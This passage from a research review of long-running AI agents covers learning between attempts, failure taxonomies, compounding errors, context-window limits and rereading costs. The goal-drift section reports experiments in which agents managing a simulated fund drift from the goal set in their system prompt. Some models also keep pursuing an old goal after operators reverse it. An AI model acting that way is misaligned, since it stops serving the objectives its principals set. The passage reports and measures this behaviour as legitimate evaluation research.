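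The benchmarks also score agents differently. EdgeBench's curve uses the best result so far, which can rise through luck, whereas an EBR-bench agent must perform in the last two games. *EdgeBench* tested the effect of luck on 17 tasks by giving Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs, with everything erased in between and only the best result kept. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the six scored 36.1, so luck can't explain the whole rise. However, the 6.9-point advantage combines what the agent had learned with the work it had already done.

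EdgeBench also gives agents much more detailed feedback. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave, and the judge scored each part of the result separately. Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. But the agent could see from the separate scores that its weakest part was the calculation of how the two black holes moved. It concentrated on that, and within an hour the score for that part rose from 64 to 89. An Earthborne Rangers agent, by contrast, has to discover what earns points, and a bad result may come from the deck, the route, the tactics or the shuffle.

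Other coding contests are closer to EdgeBench in this respect. In *LLM Skirmish*, models write scripts that fight one another and can change them after each of five rounds. Four of the five models raised their win rate over the rounds. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest opponents, but better models may simply practise more, so this doesn't prove that the practice helped. In both contests, the agent can write a lesson into its program, which then applies it every time without the agent having to remember it.

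The two studies suggest that models became much better at using feedback to improve a piece of work before they became any better at using lessons from earlier attempts when starting over. *EdgeBench* found that learning speed had risen eightfold by April 2026, while Epoch AI saw no improvement in learning between games over roughly the same period. Learning between games improved only with the models of the late summer and autumn. Restarting EdgeBench tasks with an empty folder and only the agent's notes would test this directly.

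### Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is a video game in which a player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower and fighting enemies. Every run starts with a basic deck and a new random arrangement of enemies and rewards, so a player has to learn general tactics instead of memorising a route.

Models have become far better at it. Ou and Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, introduced SpireClimb, a benchmark in which models play by clicking on the screen. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the October results alongside estimates for top human players:

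| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, easiest | 98% | – | – |
| Original, hardest | 17% | 20% | About 85% |
| Sequel, hardest | 35% | – | About 95% |

The original is nearly ten years old, and models know a great deal about it from training. The sequel came out in 2026, so Astra's 35% suggests that Astra isn't only repeating advice about the original, although the sequel's hardest setting is also easier. All of these figures measure performance rather than improvement, so a model could achieve them without learning anything from one run to the next.

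Anthropic reported that access to file-based memory improved Fable 5's results in Slay the Spire three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. The capability view predicts this result, which also fits the rise in learning scores on EBR-bench. But the ratio doesn't show how much either model improved, since three extra floors against one gives the same ratio as thirty against ten. Files can also help an agent within a single run, so the result may not reflect learning between runs.

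To find out which notes help, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built an agent that plays the sequel using a memory made of separable parts. For every decision, the harness writes a new prompt from five sources: fixed instructions, the format for legal moves, the rules of the relevant cards and enemies, summaries of past games, and a library of tactical guides. Each guide has a trigger, so it appears only in the kind of situation it was written for. The prompt never includes the raw history of earlier decisions, so the agent can carry information from one game to the next only through the summaries or the guides.

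At the easiest difficulty, the agent won 3 out of 10 games with neither the summaries of past games nor the guides, 6 with both, and 6 with only the guides. The guides therefore seem useful and the summaries unnecessary, at least at this level.

Ten games per version is too few to be confident that the guides made a difference. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a gap at least this large would turn up about 37% of the time even if the guides had no effect. By a standard calculation, they would need around 40 games per version to reliably detect a real difference between 30% and 60%. The result also seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents largely ignored condensed lessons. The triggers may explain the conflict, because a guide that appears at the right moment leaves the agent less to work out.

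The agent won 6 games out of 10 whether its library of guides was written by people or produced by its own software filling in templates. In a separate series of games, Cheng and colleagues let the memory grow between runs while the agent moved up a difficulty level after each win and tried again after each loss. It got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8 out of 10. An agent that keeps retrying can also move up by luck, so this is weaker evidence of learning than a comparison with and without memory.

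Agents can also improve through sources other than their own notes. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes DemoEvolve, a system that uses demonstrations by human players to revise a model's harness. On the sequel's easiest difficulty, this raised the average floor the agent reached from 18 to 29 in games it had not seen while the harness was being revised.

For comparison, a program that learns by changing its weights has come close to the best human players. 8e9f, in *Amber Eye*, trained a neural network from scratch on a desktop computer for about a month. After about 13.8 million practice games, it won 90 of 100 games at the original game's hardest difficulty. It examines up to 262,000 positions before each move. An agent can therefore improve a great deal from experience that changes its weights, but this program played far more games than any human player or notes-based agent could.

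## Which kinds of failure shrink with capability, and which persist?

Researchers have to read failed runs and sort the mistakes by kind to find out which of an agent's failures have become rarer, because a rising score doesn't show this. Two large studies did this in 2026, and they seem to contradict each other about memory, which matters most to an agent that relies on notes.

### Two studies that disagree about memory

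In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by controlled amounts. They measure a task's length as the fewest useful actions that could complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't count. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes at least eight actions. To lengthen a task, they either insert a step that the agent can't skip, such as a permission check, or join several short tasks into one.

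The more than 700 tasks cover web browsing, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated robot. Across over 3,100 runs, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell sharply in every domain once tasks exceeded a certain length. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest to 7% on the longest, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 4%.

A language model judge then sorted the failures into seven categories: changes in the environment, misread instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgetting, accumulated earlier errors, and memory limits. A single run can fall into several categories. On a sample of 40 runs, the judge's labels matched one expert's with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.61. The categories are therefore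 usable, but the boundaries between them are somewhat unclear, and 40 runs is a small sample for checking the labels on thousands.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, and that scaling up models won't be enough to fix them. Their published totals support the claim about planning better than the one about memory. Forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of the failures, so memory alone must account for less, though its share may be higher on the longest tasks.

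The claim about scaling goes beyond the evidence. HORIZON tested two models from 2025, both long superseded, and compared neither with an earlier or later version, so it can't show what a better model would change.

Some of the failures also seem to be caused by the test itself. In the robot tasks, the model writes its whole plan before the robot moves, so it can't look again after grasping the wrong cube. In three of the published operating-system runs, the agent drops its task and counts the files in the /etc folder. Forgetting is unlikely to lead to the same detour in three different tasks, so the cause is more likely something in the prompt or the test environment.

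The second study found almost no memory failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use through a command line, and bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software engineering and computer-use runs into ten families, and judged whether each was a new error (a "root mistake") or a consequence of an earlier one.

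| Family | Share of all mistakes | Root mistakes within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Judging its own progress | 4.3% | 19% |
| Stopping too early or too late | 2.7% | 62% |
| Testing its work | 2.6% | 43% |
| Perception | 1.5% | 51% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% |
| Output format | 0.9% | 68% |

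Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Suppose a user tells an agent never to touch a certain folder, and the agent later deletes it while the instruction is still in its context window. HORIZON counts this as forgetting. Rahman and colleagues have separate categories for ignoring constraints and drifting off task, both in the planning family. They also defined a category for failing to use needed information that is in the context, but their judge never assigned it.

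The two studies also count different things. HORIZON labels failed runs, while Rahman and colleagues count every mistake, so an agent that retries a broken command ten times adds ten action mistakes to their total.

Neither study provides much evidence about long-running agents that depend on notes. The software and computer-use runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. Few of them could have exceeded a context window, so the 1.2% is a poor estimate of how often an agent loses information over weeks of play.

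### Root mistakes and their consequences

Action mistakes make up a large share of the total, but almost two thirds of them were consequences of an earlier mistake. In the castle example, misreading the message about the iron door would be the root mistake, and each later push on the door would be a consequence. Reasoning and planning errors were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong. An agent that keeps issuing useless commands is therefore often acting on a false belief it formed earlier, as Opus 4.5 did when it searched Silph Co. while treating floor items as worthless.

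After that first mistake, agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged in their reasoning that anything had gone wrong. When they did notice, it was usually because the environment had displayed an error message. When no error was visible, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. These figures exclude roughly 43% of the failed runs, in which problems built up gradually and the annotators could find no single turning point.

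Noticing a mistake and recovering from it were quite separate. Judging by their reasoning, agents doing software engineering overlooked the first mistake 76% of the time. Yet they solved the task in 72% of all software runs with a first mistake, noticed or not, because failing tests showed them what to fix. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, since the environment gave them much less feedback. The pattern was similar in all four harnesses the study compared. It also fits the contrast between EdgeBench, where detailed feedback helped agents improve for hours, and the board game in EBR-bench, where a bad result could have many causes.

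The study pooled runs from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 without comparing generations, so it can't show whether agents are getting better at catching their first error. In the study's one test of newer models, Rahman and colleagues gave finished runs to six models and asked them to find the first mistake. On software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the exact step 7% of the time, GPT-5.5 22%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six, 27%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps 49% of the time. Picking the exact step is harder than noticing that something is wrong, but these figures are low for models much stronger than the ones that made the mistakes.

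Scout, a far smaller model with 4 billion parameters, did better after training on the annotated runs. When it chose among several attempts by the same agent, success on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Scout's and the agent's weights were both frozen while they worked, so a system can recognise a bad run while its weights are frozen. However, choosing between finished attempts is easier than rescuing one halfway through.

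### Does one mistake cause the next?

In the software runs, 3% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40% after a wrong one. This doesn't prove that the first error caused the second, because a hard task will produce both. To test whether it did, someone has to change only the errors in the history.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of many common words, each with a number. On every turn it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after both words is 7.

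They begin with a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error ruins the task, then the chance of completing *t* steps is *p* to the power *t*. The number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99.9%, the task can be about 693 steps long, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy makes the possible task ten times longer.

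Real models did worse than this, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the growing input or the models' own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by writing artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. They measured accuracy on turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. More errors in the history led to more new errors. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a history full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

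With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so size largely fixed the problem of long input over that distance. These models still showed self-conditioning, meaning that their accuracy fell as the share of past errors rose. Reasoning eliminated this effect, at least in this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right.

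Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers without it, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 with it and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the failure disappeared in these models. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for success instead of a plausible continuation. Or removing the reasoning from earlier turns, as the set-up did, may have helped the model approach each turn afresh. The second reason seems at odds with ARC-AGI-3, where models did much better when they kept their earlier reasoning. But the task here was to keep a running total, which involves no unfinished plan, so the models lost little when their earlier reasoning was removed.

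Later work found that wrong solutions in the prompt can still mislead reasoning models on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each before writing their own. Most open-weight models scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on mathematics. Their new solutions also resembled the wrong ones in structure, even when the prompt explicitly labelled the draft as wrong. When the smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, it became less accurate with each round.

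One wrong draft lowered the strongest models' scores much less. Averaged over the paper's four sets of contest problems, the drop was 33 points for GPT-OSS-20B, about 3 for GPT-5 and about 2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3 and Nemotron models lost about as much as the smaller ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the strongest models' advantage, because they were already near full marks and the wrong drafts came from weaker models, whose errors may have been easy for them to spot. Still, the effect seems to shrink as models improve, which the capability view predicts.

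### The no-recovery bottleneck

One remedy for a model misled by its past errors is to hide them. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason first. But doing so creates a problem that Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, call the no-recovery bottleneck.

The experiment used a puzzle in which a player swaps two blocks of coloured pieces along a row by sliding and jumping. With *n* pieces on each side, the solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 moves for 13 pieces. The prompt explains the winning strategy, so the model only has to carry it out. In the most extreme set-up, every move is a separate call to the model. The model reads the current position, chooses one move and writes down the new position, which is the only information passed on to the next call.

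This generally worked better than letting the model write out the whole solution, because old errors couldn't distract it. But if the model writes down a wrong position, the next call treats it as correct and has no history to check it against. A notes-based agent has a similar problem when its history is gone but a false note about the current state remains.

Taking a vote among many answers should help if the errors are random. On most moves the models hardly ever erred, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, and then the same wrong answer usually won the vote. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces a side, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16. A longer puzzle was easier if it contained no move that the model consistently got wrong.

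The hard moves differed between models, so they don't depend only on the puzzle. The newer model, GPT-5.2, got further than o4-mini, which solved 16% of puzzles with 12 pieces and none with 13 using the same voting method and low reasoning effort. Greater capability therefore shifted the bottleneck but did not remove it for GPT-5.2.

Pushkin and Abbé's own method, also called LEAD, has the model forecast eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagree, and combines forecasts made from neighbouring positions. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17, where voting had failed completely.

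*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports something similar in other fully predictable environments. Agents that looked ahead often recovered from an early error, while agents that chose one step at a time rarely did. The paper attributes the failures to step-by-step choice rather than the model's capacity, but the results for o4-mini and GPT-5.2 suggest that both matter. In either case, the remedy was a better procedure with the same model weights, so frozen weights were not the obstacle.

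### Goal drift

An agent can also carry out each step competently while pursuing the wrong goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats this as a separate failure called goal drift, in which the agent's objective silently shifts.

In the standard experiment (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Report*), an agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt gives it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the two goals require different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent receives news stories and emails that favour the other goal, but none contains an order to change course. The drift score compares the agent's investments with those of an undisturbed run. If the undisturbed agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal and the pressured agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2.

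All four models, from the Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o families, drifted from their goal to some degree. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent emphatically that profit was its only goal reduced drift considerably. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost entirely to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues found evidence that drift came partly from pattern-matching, with agents increasingly imitating the actions already in their context.

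*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original kind of pressure, every newer model stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 quarters. The study also used a more explicit prompt, which could have helped, but GPT-4o-mini still drifted with the same prompt, so the prompt can't account for the whole improvement.

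In the next experiment, GPT-4o-mini played the first 30 quarters and drifted from its goal, then a newer model took over with that history in its context. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-235B mostly continued the drift. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but didn't pursue it fully. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a harder version, where the assigned goal changes partway through, only GPT-5.1 always got back to zero drift within ten quarters. The other models often spent new money on the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held.

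This matters to any agent that resumes work from a record of earlier work, because the record can lead it away from its goal even though the goal is still in its prompt. The harmful history here came from a much weaker model, and a long-running agent would not normally inherit such a history. But in a related test, Menon and colleagues gave each model its own history and reversed the goal in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on 2026 models.

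Evidence from ordinary tasks also suggests that it is becoming rare for agents to lose track of their goals. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a 2025 study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed within a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops.

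A year later, *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on building 3D browser games from an empty folder. The builds averaged about 1,000 calls to the model, and the longest took 14,407. The agents rarely lost track of the goal, though they had a detailed written specification to return to, which must have helped. Even the best model met less than two thirds of the functional requirements.

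### Six kinds of failure across generations

In the table below, "shrinking" means that newer models show clearly less of the failure, "persisting" means that it was still common in the most recent models tested for it, and "unmeasured" means that nobody has counted it across model generations. No single study covers all six kinds of failure, so the quality of the evidence varies widely.

| Failure | Evidence of change across generations | Verdict |
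|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Claude 3.7 often couldn't tell doors from trees in Pokémon. Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road, and Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots alone. | Shrinking |
| Loops | Opus 4.8 spent about 490 actions repeating failed theories on one ARC-AGI-3 level. With its reasoning retained, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. For runs lasting weeks, there are only viewers' impressions. | Shrinking |
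| Lost goals | All four models drifted in the test by Arike and colleagues. Under similar pressure, the newer models tested by Menon and colleagues barely drifted, though many still continued a weaker agent's drift. | Shrinking |
| False beliefs kept in notes | Opus 4.6 got through the Cinnabar Mansion much faster than Opus 4.5, which had recorded false rules about its switches. But Fable 5 kept the wrong name of its game through 61 updates to its notes. | Unmeasured |
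| Uncorrected first errors | GPT-5.2 solved longer puzzles than o4-mini but still got stuck on particular moves, as Pushkin and Abbé found. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 usually failed to locate the first mistake in another agent's run. Nobody has published such tests of later models. | Persisting |
| Narrow exploration | In EBR-bench, Opus 4.8 tried fewer kinds of deck than Opus 4.1. GPT-6 Astra later exploited a card that earlier models had undervalued, but Epoch AI hasn't published new counts of the decks models try. | Persisting |

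## Have longer context windows reduced the need for notes?

An agent could work without notes if its context window held the whole run and the model could use all of it well. Since 2025, models have become much better at using a nearly full window. But the longest runs produce roughly a hundred times more text than the largest common windows can hold.

### Advertised length and usable length

The advertised context window, which is the longest input a model accepts, has hardly changed for many leading models. Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a window of one million tokens in early 2024, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists the same size for a model released in June 2026. The usable length is how long the input can be while the model still finds and combines information about as well as it does in a short prompt. It depends on the task, so researchers measure it with several kinds of test.

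The easiest test is the needle in a haystack, in which the tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. For example, the tester might hide a sentence in a pile of essays saying that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week, then ask for the classmate's best writing advice. The question and the sentence share so many words that the model can answer by matching them, and by 2025 leading models were nearly perfect on this test.

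Other tests require the model to tell similar items apart or to combine scattered ones. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, then has to reproduce one particular answer. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs", which requires the model to keep track of the poems' order. The harder version has eight similar items.

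GraphWalks fills the context window with one-way links between points that have random names. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→E. One type of question asks for the parents of D, the points that link directly to it. The answer is B and C. Another type asks for every point exactly two steps from A. The answer is D. A real test has far more links, and the relevant ones may be anywhere in the input. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found. If there are four right answers and the model gives three of them plus one wrong one, both shares are 75%, and so is the F1 score.

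### What Chroma found in 2025

Tasks with long inputs are often harder in other ways too, so a low score on one doesn't prove that length was the problem. To control for this, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) kept the question and the hidden sentence the same and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around them. It tested 18 models, including Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and with the sentence in 11 different positions.

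The models became less reliable as the input grew. Their reliability fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike in meaning, although the better models could answer the same questions when the input was short. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference.

Chroma also added near misses, sentences that resemble the answer but don't answer the question, such as one about a college *professor* who advised writing every day. One near miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. Claude models often replied that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. An agent's own history is full of near misses, because its failed attempts at a task such as opening a door look much like the one that worked.

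Chroma also asked 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting the models reason first improved both results but did not close the gap. The test resembles a comparison between a full history and a perfect note, but it overstates how well an agent's own notes would work. The passages came from people who already knew the question, whereas an agent has to write its notes before it knows what it will need.

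Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it published its code. Chroma could not explain the decline. Oddly, models did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text.

### Scores since then

Newer models lose much less accuracy on long inputs than older models. The table gives scores in percent, which can be compared only between models on the same test.

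| Test and input lengths | Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks, points at a set distance (256K, 1M) | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| GraphWalks, parents (256K, 1M) | Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| MRCR v2, eight items (256K–512K, 512K–1M) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
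| | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 96.3 |

The Claude scores come from Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. The GPT scores come from OpenAI's launch page for Astra.

The clearest improvement is from Sol to Astra, with the shortfall from a perfect score on the longest inputs dropping from 26.2 points to 3.7. The software developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have solved a long-standing problem. Claude's scores in the table rose more slowly, by about five points on the hardest test between Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 is larger, but it isn't purely a difference between generations because Opus 4.8 belongs to a less capable tier of models.

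Mythos 5 still loses almost 12 points on that test between 256,000 and one million tokens. Context rot may not explain the whole drop, because Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input is also a larger graph, which makes the problem harder.

Several published scores don't belong in the table. For example, Anthropic lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4% on the hardest GraphWalks test, but took that figure from OpenAI. Anthropic tested its own models with a clarified prompt and gave full marks for a correct empty answer, so these changes may explain some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude.

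There is no comparable series for Gemini. BestHub's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 25.9% on MRCR v2, but it is inconsistent about the input length used for its GPT-5.4 figure. AIGazine reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at one million tokens, compared with about 18.5% for an earlier Claude model. If these secondary reports are right, Claude made its largest gain in early 2026, before the models in the table.

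The published record of long-context scores largely ends in September. OpenAI left the Claude and Gemini columns of its MRCR table blank, and comparable scores for Gemini 4, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra don't seem to exist. In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic replaced GraphWalks with ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a compiled copy it can't decompile.

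An agent makes five attempts at each ProgramBench task. Each attempt has a fresh budget of up to one million tokens, and each one after the first starts with the code from the previous attempt. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first attempt and 93% after the fifth, compared with 80% and 90% for Opus 4.8. Although the test is meant to measure the use of long context, the agent made the later gains without its earlier context, by continuing from the code it had saved in files.

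### A web agent with a long history

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can act sensibly after a long conversation, which is harder than finding a poem in one. The fall from 40–50% to below 10% that Albayaydh and colleagues cite comes from this study.

Researchers split each of 56 web tasks into two parts. In one illustration, the agent first finds hotels near an airport, and later has to work out which airport the user means when asked to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

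GPT-4.1 succeeded 44.4% of the time with no history inserted and 2.7% of the time with 150,000 tokens of it, although that history filled less than a sixth of the model's advertised context window. The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Across all history lengths, about 44% of GPT-4.1's runs and 43% of o4-mini's ended in a loop, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7. Telling an agent to recognise loops and try something else rarely got it out of one.

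Agents also lost track of the goal. One task asked for a map of a Six Flags amusement park, but the last unrelated task in the history was a search for restaurants on Yelp, and the agent tended to keep looking for restaurants. Albayaydh and colleagues play down failed retrieval as a cause, but in Chung and colleagues' figures, agents never got back to the right website in 40–72% of runs, depending on the model.

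The experiment probably overstates the effect of length, because the agent carries on from where it left off when nothing is inserted, but in every other condition it starts on the website of an unrelated task and has to navigate back. The mix of failures also showed no clear trend as the history grew.

Chung and colleagues then had the model begin each step by briefly summarizing the parts of the history that mattered to the current task. At 150,000 tokens, this modestly improved the results of GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7. The full history was still in the window, so the summary can't have restored missing information. It probably helped by putting the relevant facts right before the model's decision. Notes can therefore be useful even when the full history fits in the window.

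Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with the leading models of late 2026. The closest substitutes are two benchmarks from the start of the year, *LOCA-bench* and *AgentLongBench*, which predate all the models in the table above. Both found that agents did worse as their histories grew.

In one example from *LOCA-bench* (2026), an agent searching a product catalogue fetched the first 100 items, found no match, and stopped as if it had seen the whole catalogue. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that length alone did not explain the failures. Even when the total length was the same, models had trouble keeping track of facts that changed over many steps and of details buried in dense tool output. The memory systems it tested did not reliably help. An agent has to track changes to handle the switches in Pokémon's Cinnabar Mansion, but MRCR and GraphWalks don't test this ability because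 nothing in their inputs changes.

### How many steps fit in a window

The number of steps that fit in a context window depends on how many tokens each step adds. In Hu's FireRed session, Fable 5 wrote about 260 tokens per turn, and each turn also added a screenshot, so 1,000 tokens per step is a reasonable rough estimate for a game like this. In ARC-AGI-3, the screen alone takes more than 4,000 tokens per step.

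The table's figures are for a harness that compacts the history only when the window is full, and they leave out the small space that instructions and summaries take up. A run of 100,000 steps at 1,000 tokens each produces 100 million tokens. That fills a 200,000-token window 500 times, with 499 compactions in between.

| Tokens per step | Steps in 200,000 tokens | Steps in 1 million tokens | Compactions in 100,000 steps, 200,000-token window | Compactions in 100,000 steps, 1-million-token window |
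|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 2,000 | 249 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 499 | 99 |
| 5,000 | 40 | 200 | 2,499 | 499 |

In the castle example, the agent learns about the key at step 40 and meets the cook at step 900. At 1,000 tokens per step, the smaller window fills at step 200, so the agent needs a note or a good summary. The larger window still holds the original message at step 900, so the agent can ask for the key without a note. If it met the cook at step 5,000, it would need a note with either window.

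Fewer compactions also mean fewer chances to lose a detail. Suppose each compaction independently has a 1% chance of dropping a certain fact. The fact would survive 99 compactions about 37% of the time, but 499 compactions less than 1% of the time. But a summary that covers one million tokens has to leave out more than an equally long summary that covers 200,000. If that raised the chance of losing the fact to 5% per compaction, the fact would survive 99 compactions less than 1% of the time, and the larger window would have no advantage.

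### The price of rereading

A long history also costs money, because the harness sends the whole prompt to the model at every step. Model developers cache text the model has already read, which means they store its processed form, and they charge less to reuse it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens for ordinary input and $0.20 for cached input.

If an agent fills a window of *W* tokens before each compaction, its prompt is about *W*/2 tokens long on average. Over *N* steps it therefore rereads about

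*N* × *W*/2 tokens

The number of tokens an agent adds per step doesn't change how much it rereads over a given number of steps, because longer steps fill the window sooner. A run of 100,000 steps rereads about 10 billion tokens with a 200,000-token window and 50 billion with a million-token window. At Fable 5.2's cached price, this rereading costs $2,000 and $10,000 respectively, excluding new input and output. Without caching, it would cost $80,000 and $400,000.

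These prices are falling quickly. In June, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5 and counted cached tokens at a tenth of that price in the model's system card. At that rate, rereading would have cost $50,000 in the million-token version of the run. But at any price, a window five times as long costs five times as much to reread.

Cost may be one reason Anthropic does not always use the whole window. When it tested Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on the web research benchmark BrowseComp, it compacted the history at 200,000 tokens, although both models have million-token windows. Anthropic gave no reason, and accuracy may have mattered too. Epoch AI's tests suggest that the best point to compact depends on the model, since compacting earlier helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Fable 5.

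### What larger windows remove and what they postpone

When a task fits inside the context window, a model that uses the window well mostly doesn't need notes as a record. Anthropic left compaction out of its tests of Mythos 5 on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks with a budget of 980,000 tokens each, because compaction made no significant difference. In such tasks, the agent doesn't have to guess in advance which facts will matter, and having to guess causes many of the failures that the structural view predicts. A larger window doesn't help an agent that misread the screen or drew the wrong conclusion from it. The collapses of agents running simulated businesses also did not correlate with their windows filling up.

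In longer runs, the same problem returns at the first compaction. A million-token window delays that compaction from step 200 to step 1,000, which is only 1% of the way through a 100,000-step run. Holding the whole run in context would take a window of 100 million tokens, and near the end, rereading that context would cost about $20 per step at Fable 5.2's cached price.

Searching the old history takes much less compute than rereading it. In September, OpenAI planned to make notes and the ability to search earlier context windows the default for Astra in Codex within weeks, even though Astra had just scored 96.3% on the longest version of MRCR.

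## Do stronger models still have disastrous runs?

A tail failure is a rare run that goes far worse than the model's average run. Averages hide such runs. In an invented example, two agents each manage a shop for a year, ten times. The first makes $10,000 every time, while the second makes $12,000 nine times and loses $8,000 once. Both average $10,000, but an owner who hires the second agent for one year has a one in ten chance of losing $8,000.

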